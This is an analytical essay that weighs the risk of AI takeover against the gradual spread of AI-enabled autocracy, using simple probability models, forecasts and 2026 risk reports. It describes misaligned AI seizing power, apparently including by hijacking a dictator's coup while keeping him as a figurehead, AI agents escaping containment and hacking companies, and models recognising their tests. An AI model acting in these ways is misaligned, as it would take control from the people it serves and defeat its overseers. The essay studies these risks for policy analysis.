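An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so a takeover would change who controls the future but would not leave it empty. MacAskill concludes in his Forethought essay that anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

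MacAskill makes a similar point about extinction. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If we put both chances at 50%, there is a 75% chance that someone would replace us. If AI caused the extinction, the AI itself would already be here as the replacement.

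Comparing a takeover with a worldwide AI autocracy therefore means comparing two kinds of ruler. A dictator, being human, might care about some of the things other people care about, while a misaligned AI might care about none of them. The AI would also have no particular reason to be cruel, however.

A takeover could also be what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a "global value lock-in", an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A single AI with fixed goals and control of the world would fit this definition. Several AI systems with different goals might not, because they could fight or bargain for a long time over whose goals won. Even a single AI might have trouble keeping its successors loyal, because it could fail to give a more intelligent successor the goals it intended, just as its own makers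 had failed with it.

But in all of these cases, humans would probably lose control of the future permanently, because to regain it they would have to beat an opponent that had already beaten them when they were stronger.

An AI takeover and a world dictatorship can each prevent the other. A dictator whose AI reliably obeyed him would stop anyone else from building a dangerous rival. But to get that far, he would have to trust AI to seize power for him, and he could not easily ask people to check it, since most of them would oppose his plan. If the AI were misaligned, it could use his coup to take power itself. It might keep him in office for a while because a human leader was useful in dealing with foreign governments. To outsiders, this would look like one more country becoming an AI autocracy.

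### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it from them, and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues introduced this idea in 2025 as "gradual disempowerment", which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts with the sudden seizure of power in older accounts. The idea is that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests largely because they needed people to function. As AI competes better with people in labour, decision-making, art and companionship, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

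In von Knebel's account of automation, human owners and rulers gain the bargaining power that citizens lose. In gradual disempowerment, the rulers eventually lose their influence too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that both could happen, because a government can strengthen its control at the people's expense and several parties can also lose control at once. For example, a ministry might use AI to watch citizens more closely while its officials stop understanding the AI advice they approve.

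*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That is a weakness, because people who were losing their jobs and influence might vote, strike or riot to slow AI down. But they would have to do so while votes and strikes still worked.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, considers a slow loss more likely than a sudden one. Today's AI agents are highly capable but too unreliable to carry out a takeover. To make them reliable, companies will probably reorganise human work around them, and Skorburg worries more about that reorganisation than about a rebellion.

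Gradual disempowerment would make the spread of autocracy irrelevant only once no one, including dictators, could change society's direction. Until then, people in an open society could lose influence to machines and still come under a dictator's rule.

### What a contained disaster would change

A disaster can discredit the government responsible for it. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government waited two days to announce the accident, and by then Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Twenty years later, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. But he had reason to prefer that explanation to one that blamed his own reforms, and the Soviet Union had many other problems.

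The political scientist Jane Dawson, in *Eco-Nationalism* (1996), found that anti-nuclear campaigns in Lithuania and Ukraine partly stood in for campaigns for independence and faded once independence came. The Chernobyl accident gave people a cause to organise around, but they could organise openly only because Gorbachev had begun to tolerate protest. An AI autocracy that could identify every organiser would have much less to fear from a comparable disaster caused by misaligned AI.

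Accidents can also slow a technology down, but not equally in every country. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had shut its reactors by 1990, but the Soviet Union brought more reactors of the Chernobyl type into service. An AI disaster would give open societies more time only if autocracies slowed down too. If voters in open societies forced a halt to AI development while autocracies continued, those societies could lose their lead.

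A disaster can also strengthen the state. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. By then, a federal privacy board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The country remained a democracy, but it took fourteen years to correct part of the excess.

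Other democracies have fared worse under emergency rule. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) found that 60 democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one between 1974 and 2016. Some of that difference may arise because governments declare emergencies in countries that are already in trouble. Erosion is also hard to stop. Von Knebel cites a finding that only a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid a complete breakdown.

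An AI disaster could be much worse for freedom if the AI that caused it was easy to hide. Governments would want to know who else was running dangerous systems. If such systems needed enormous data centres, inspectors could watch the data centres and leave citizens alone. If they could run on ordinary computers, governments would have a reason to watch everybody, and AI would make that affordable.

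So far, AI has caused only much smaller incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incident was much worse than the company had first implied. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien campaign against building superintelligence, but the companies involved have also published accounts of the hacking.

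In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The Chinese magazine writer 笛苇 (2026) reports in *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX then all said they favoured slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he could pause training if necessary.

The clearest result so far has been more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Development has not obviously slowed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. These developments don't show how a government would react if AI killed thousands of people.

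A contained disaster would usually change the speed of the spread without ending it. Suppose a free country has a 1% chance of being absorbed each year. Over twenty years, it has an 82% chance of staying free. That chance would rise to 90% if the disaster halved the yearly risk throughout the period, or fall to 67% if emergency powers doubled it. Once the yearly risk returned to 1%, the spread would continue as before. The disaster would interrupt the spread only if it led to something lasting, such as an enforceable treaty or a union of states.

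### Which regimes are more exposed

Autocracies may be easier for AI to capture than democracies. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI might need to manipulate only one man in a dictatorship, while an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

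Harari's argument works best for AI that gains power by persuasion. An AI that could design new weapons or take over an army's robots would not need anyone's consent. Democracies also have weak points. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A fault in their systems could therefore affect many firms at once.

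An autocrat also has a strong motive to hand over power to machines. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that surveillance alone does not free him from human enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Replacing them with AI would help only if the AI obeyed him. *Algorithmic A-Legality* warns that autonomous AI agents could break the law and act seditiously. If they did, a ruler who had dismissed his human enforcers would have nobody to send against them.

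Fear and secrecy make faults harder to find. Soviet designers knew before 1986 that the control rods in Chernobyl-type reactors could briefly increase the reaction they were meant to stop, but the operators on duty did not. In an AI autocracy, an engineer who suspected the ruler's favourite AI of deceiving the ruler might decide it was safer to say nothing.

Democracies are exposed to this risk mainly through commercial competition. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that if avoiding loss of control takes a lot of safety work, intense competition makes developers less likely to do enough of it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility and could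 raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier. He may be right, but any company near the frontier could make the same argument for staying there.

China's ruling party has begun to discuss the danger of misaligned AI in public. In November 2026, an essay in its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet (Jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Some readers may see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for a slowdown. Four days after the essay appeared, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short record of their meeting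 adds little detail. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

At the end of 2026, an accident with the most capable AI would be more likely to start in the United States, because that AI is there. An open society has a better chance of learning from a small accident, since journalists and outside investigators can contradict a company's first account. If autocracies had equally capable AI, they would probably be more likely to let a small failure grow into a large one. An AI takeover would affect everyone wherever it started, though a contained disaster might mainly hurt the country that caused it.

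### Current estimates of the danger

The most detailed assessments cover models that already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models as low. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had previously rated it "very low".

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones. It acknowledges that the models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly as the models grow.

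METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged in October that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

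Assurances that models are safe because their capabilities are limited will stop being valid as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

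Estimates for future AI are much higher but rest on much less evidence. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

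*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of MIRI researchers that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. It argues that such AI would very likely pursue its own goals and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, who thought a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years was a reasonable number to give governments but personally put the existential threat at more than 50%.

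Researchers also disagree about where the danger would come from. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AI does roughly what its developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If it does, RohanS gives an 80% chance that this will remain true through early superintelligence, for a combined probability of about 72%. RohanS still puts the risk from the rare exceptions above 10%. If RohanS is right, years of good behaviour would be only limited evidence of safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks more of the danger comes from AI that consistently has bad goals.

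Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. An expert's estimate can therefore sound much better founded than it is. This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but not a reason to assume the risk is zero. The figures do show that some well-informed people consider the danger large enough to affect any forecast about autocracy.

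### What takeover risk does to the case against slow absorption

According to 笛苇, Altman wrote in September that AI progress could end badly in two ways. Humans could lose control of the future to AI, or AI could concentrate too much power in one person, company or country. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress other people than about AI killing everyone. A completed AI takeover would halt the spread of AI autocracy, because it would leave no open societies for autocrats to absorb.

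Let *x* be the chance that extinction or takeover happens before autocracy has covered the world. Let *p* be the chance that autocracy would cover the world if neither happened. The overall chance of complete absorption is then

(1 − *x*) × *p*

If *p* is 30% and *x* is 20%, the overall chance is 24%. A policy that cuts *p* by ten percentage points then cuts the overall chance by eight. The value of preventing absorption therefore falls by a fifth, and it would fall below a tenth of its original level only if *x* exceeded 90%.

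The discount applies only to the probability of absorption. Life under a permanent AI autocracy would be just as bad whether the chance of escaping it through a takeover had been 1% or 50%. Even if a takeover did occur, people in countries that had already fallen to autocracy would have lived under it until then.

The formula can count the takeover risk twice, because a permanent AI autocracy needs AI that reliably obeys. Suppose the alignment problem has a 50% chance of being solved. If it isn't solved, there is a 40% chance of takeover and no autocracy can be permanent. If it is solved, there is no takeover, but there is a 30% chance that autocracy covers the world. The overall chances are 20% for takeover and 15% for a worldwide autocracy. Multiplying the 15% by 0.8, the chance of no takeover, would give 12%, which is too low because in this example takeover happens only where permanent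 autocracy was already impossible.

If the takeover risk recurs every year, *x* is higher the longer absorption takes. A 10% chance over a decade implies a risk of roughly 1% per year, the same as each bloc's chance of falling in the earlier model with ten free blocs. In that model, *x* would be 91% if the takeover risk lasted as long as the spread. But the risk could fall to almost nothing if engineers learned to align AI reliably, which would also help autocrats keep their own AI loyal.

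Preventing takeover also makes absorption more likely. In the example where *p* is 30%, halving *x* from 20% to 10% raises the chance of complete absorption into a worldwide autocracy from 24% to 27%. The remaining seven percentage points would go to futures in which at least one society might still be free.

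## Which would come first

Three of the four events probably depend on AI that can do research and engineering without human help. Without it, a country would struggle to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, nobody could send out probes that build their own factories, and a misaligned system would be much less able to overpower its makers. World government is the exception, since states could unite without new technology. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive are therefore the best guide to when an interruption could come, though they differ by decades.

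### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

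Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The group had already changed its dates once in 2026, in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move this fast could move back, but both revisions responded to faster progress than the group had expected.

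Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, making perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such rapid self-improvement is too weak to justify much confidence.

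Surveys tend to give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel questioned in April and May. Under its strict definition, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. As of mid-2026, the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting website Metaculus was November 2030.

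The panel's dates are probably too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of them in September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. A decisive lead and the settlement of space both need factories as well as ideas, so they could arrive well after the AI that makes them possible.

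Will MacAskill of Forethought thinks the delay would be short by historical standards. He expects that within "years or decades" AGI will drive society through many of the technologies that could lock in its long-run course, and even a small lead could soon become decisive. But he estimates that this century will remove only about a third of the variance in how good or bad the future could be.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2045 and one of the four events follows thirty years later, about fifty years from now. If each of ten free blocs has a 1% chance of falling per century, the chance that any will have fallen by then is only 5%. If the risk is 1% per year, about four of the ten will have fallen on average, but the chance that all ten have is about 1 in 11,000. At either rate, gradual absorption looks far too slow to take in every bloc before the event occurs.

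### Counting opportunities instead of years

That comparison assumes AI brings the events closer without making absorption faster, which is doubtful. Forethought points out in its work on coups that loyal AI in government could help a head of state with surveillance, propaganda and targeting opponents before any army used it. This could end in an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the limits on his power. MacAskill also thinks rapid change would give people in power more reason to entrench themselves. Surveillance could protect them from new dangers such as widely available bioweapons, and longer lifespans would give them more years to enjoy power.

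Counting a would-be autocrat's opportunities may be more useful than counting years. Suppose that each time a free bloc puts a new generation of AI into its army, police and ministries, it has a 10% chance of becoming an AI autocracy. After ten generations, a bloc has a 35% chance of still being free. If there are ten such blocs, the last one falls after about 28 generations on average. That would take about 280 years if a generation lasts ten years, but if it lasts one year, the last bloc could fall by the mid-2050s.

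If absorption and the interrupting events sped up equally, autocracy would be no more likely to finish first. In the earlier model, the chance that all ten blocs fall before an interrupting event depends only on the ratio of the absorption rate to the event rate. If both rates rose from 1% to 10% a year, absorption would take about 29 years on average instead of 290, but it would still finish first only 9% of the time.

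They might not speed up equally, however. A coup can succeed in a day, while factories on asteroids would take years to multiply and a world government might need long negotiations. But a strongman who relies on winning elections still has to wait for them. It is therefore hard to say whether AI would accelerate absorption more than the events that could interrupt it.

The number of opportunities for blocs to fall may also be limited. MacAskill expects upheavals from new technology to stop once there is nothing important left to invent. If only twenty more generations of AI came, and each carried the same 10% risk for every free bloc, there would be a 27% chance that all ten blocs fell. On average, just over one would still be free. Any surviving free bloc would then stay free indefinitely unless something other than new technology endangered it.

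### How one event could lead to another

The four events are not independent, so their chances cannot simply be added. In one scenario, the United States automates AI research in 2028 and has a decisive lead by 2035. It uses the lead to bring other countries into a union that controls all military AI. The union then agrees on how to divide the solar system, and by 2060 its probes are leaving for other stars.

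In this sequence, a world government and the settlement of space happened only because of the decisive lead that came first. If a misaligned AI had a 10% chance of taking over at each of the three stages, the chance of avoiding takeover throughout would be 73%. An autocratic leader could follow the same path and end up ruling every star system within reach.

If several countries send probes to the stars before any of them gains a decisive lead, distance might preserve a mixture of regimes. If one country dominates the solar system first, it can decide who leaves.

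A lead could also provoke a war that prevents all of this. Suppose China sees that the United States is about to automate AI research and attacks its data centres. The United States retaliates, and both countries lose most of their advanced chips. Their frightened governments agree to ban automated AI research and let inspectors enforce the ban. No country can then gain a decisive lead through AI, settling the stars becomes a more distant prospect, and the risk of takeover falls. But police forces keep their existing surveillance systems, and open societies can still become autocracies one by one. A contained AI disaster could lead to the same ban without a war.

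Treating connected events as independent can greatly overstate the chance of an interruption. If four independent events each had a 30% chance of happening by 2075, the chance of at least one would be 76%. If all four depended on the same breakthrough and always followed from it, it would be only 30%. The actual chance is probably between these figures, because a world government could form without a breakthrough in AI and some of the events would prevent others.

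### Three possible worlds

Whether absorption finishes first depends heavily on how AI progress continues. The table gives invented rates for three possibilities, each starting with ten free blocs that fall independently. Because an event can also destroy open societies, half of all events are assumed to bring a reversal or a freeze, and the other half completion or irrelevance.

| | Rapid progress | Slow progress | Plateau |
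|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each free bloc | 2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of an event | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all ten blocs fall before an event | 0.03% | 1.5% | 75% |
| Average share still free when the event arrives | 83% | 67% | 9% |
| Chance that any bloc is free after the event | 50% | 49% | 12% |

With rapid progress, the event arrives after ten years on average. Gradual absorption finishes first in only about one in 3,000 cases. Yet in half of all cases no open society is left, because the event destroys those that remain. Someone who expects rapid progress should therefore worry much less about the slow spread of autocracy than about who gains a decisive lead and whether AI obeys its makers. This still holds if AI also makes absorption much faster, since raising the yearly risk to each bloc from 2% to 10% would raise the chance that all ten fell first to 9%.

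The slow world resembles the one described by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that people should treat AI as a normal technology unless something such as recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break. There, the interrupting events might take generations to arrive, but rulers would also be slow to automate their armies and police, and citizens would have time to adapt the law. World government might matter more than the other events. Wendt's guess that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years would by itself account for much of the assumed 1% a year.

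In the plateau case, AI stops improving, or governments stop it from improving, when it can watch and police a population but cannot cause any of the four events. The gradual absorption argument is strongest here, because an event comes only once in a thousand years on average, while the last of the ten blocs falls after about 290 years.

Edson Reistad's February 2026 draft on the EA Forum is about a similar gap in timing. Its full title suggests that stable totalitarianism might beat human extinction "to the Finish Line". If the tools of permanent repression need less advanced AI than a takeover does, they should arrive first even when progress is rapid. But with rapid progress the gap might last only a few years, which is enough time for one or two countries to fall but probably not all of them. A plateau in AI progress could extend the gap to centuries.

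The people who expect the fastest progress also give reasons to expect a pause. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Patel, Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but both guests agreed that the world needs a plan and should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty. A successful pause could greatly reduce the risk of takeover, but open societies could still be exposed to today's surveillance technology.

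However, the pause would have to last a very long time for absorption to finish. Suppose it had a 2% chance of ending each year, and so lasted fifty years on average. The chance that all ten blocs fell before the pause ended or some other event intervened would drop from 75% to about 1%. If better policing tools also raised the yearly risk to each bloc from 1% to 5%, that chance would be 33%. A treaty to pause AI would therefore be much safer for open societies if it also restricted the use of existing AI for repression, or if those societies used the time to protect themselves against coups.

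World government would also remain possible on the plateau. If countries had a 0.5% chance each year of forming one, and no other event could halt the spread of AI autocracy, there would be only a 27% chance that all ten blocs would fall to autocracy before a world government formed.

### Whether a plateau would leave regimes permanent

A plateau would also make it harder for autocracies to last forever. The most detailed arguments for permanence, from Finnveden and colleagues and from MacAskill, rely on AGI that can run the state, preserve the ruler's goals and replace disloyal officials. With only surveillance cameras and software that identifies dissidents, the ruler would still need people to operate the system and fight for him, and he would still die and need a successor. He would also have foreign rivals, which MacAskill considers an important source of change.

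The argument therefore works only within a fairly narrow range of AI abilities. If AI stops well short of AGI, regimes may last longer than they do now but still fall eventually. If it reaches AGI, regimes could become permanent, but the same AI could soon automate research and cause the other events. Progress seems unlikely to stop naturally at exactly the right level, but it is easier to imagine a deliberate halt, such as a treaty that allows governments to use AGI for administration and policing but forbids them to use it to develop better AI.

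Even a small chance of escape would change the outcome over centuries. Suppose each free bloc on the plateau has a 1% chance of falling each year, and AI autocracies last 200 years on average before becoming free again. In the long run, about a third of the blocs would be free at any given time. All ten would be unfree at once only about 2% of the time. When that happened, the first would become free after about twenty years on average.

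If AI autocracies instead lasted 1,000 years on average, only 9% of the blocs would be free in the long run. All ten would be unfree 39% of the time, in spells averaging about a century. These examples assume that a regime is just as likely to fall when it has no free neighbours. If free neighbours help to bring autocracies down, as some people think they did in the Soviet bloc, the spells with no free bloc would last longer. An autocracy that lasted a thousand years would be terrible for the people living under it, even if it was not permanent.

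### The direct route to a totalitarian world

A single totalitarian regime could also take over the world directly, without the others falling one by one first. 80,000 Hours estimates the risk of this kind of takeover at roughly 0.3% over the next century.

An earlier version of the profile gave a probability of only about 1 in 30,000. It multiplied a 10% chance that someone would invent an AI system that gave its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the first state to have it would be totalitarian or become so, and a 1% chance that this state could entrench its rule forever. The newer estimate is about a hundred times higher because the three numbers rose to 25%, 25% and 5%. The middle one rose most, partly because it is now the chance that any leader or group will try to entrench their rule, and a totalitarian state no longer has to get the technology first. A revision this large suggests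 that neither estimate is very reliable.

Readers had objected that the earlier figure was far too low. One saw no clear basis for the 1%, and asked why the regime needed a decisive edge from the start and whether a corporation could become the totalitarian power.

80,000 Hours argues that most countries would have a strong incentive to stop a permanent totalitarian superpower, because it would be bad for all of them. Another critic, a researcher, questioned how strongly they would resist, since autocracies often cooperate. Germany, Italy and Japan did so in the 1930s and 1940s, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to have a loose alliance today. The objection is reasonable, but Germany, Italy and Japan lost their war, and the Soviet Union fought on the other side after Germany attacked it.

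The two sides' views are closer than their numbers. The researcher also considered it very unlikely that one totalitarian regime would control the whole future, and was mainly worried about a regime that controlled a substantial part of it. The profile says that the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be for a regime to entrench itself in one great power and influence decisions such as how to govern space. But the 0.3% is for a regime that also gains a decisive advantage over rivals, so it leaves out most cases in which a regime keeps only its own country. The chance that some country becomes a permanent AI autocracy should be higher, and the first step of gradual absorption requires only one such country.

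The 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible also looks low at the end of 2026. If AGI alone would make it possible, using the Forecasting Research Institute survey's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 would raise the overall estimate from 0.3% to 1%. The increase should be somewhat smaller, because permanent rule also requires AI that reliably obeys the ruler. The 5% chance of success is much harder to check, and it depends partly on how many free countries are left to resist.

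The slow and direct routes could therefore combine. In the model with ten free blocs and a 1% yearly risk, seven fall within about 110 years on average, and the remaining three take another 180. If the autocracies cooperated and could conquer the last three, they would not have to wait those 180 years. On the plateau, the chance that seven blocs fall before an interrupting event is 90%, compared with 75% for all ten. With rapid progress, the chance for seven is only about 2%, because an interrupting event would probably come long before then.
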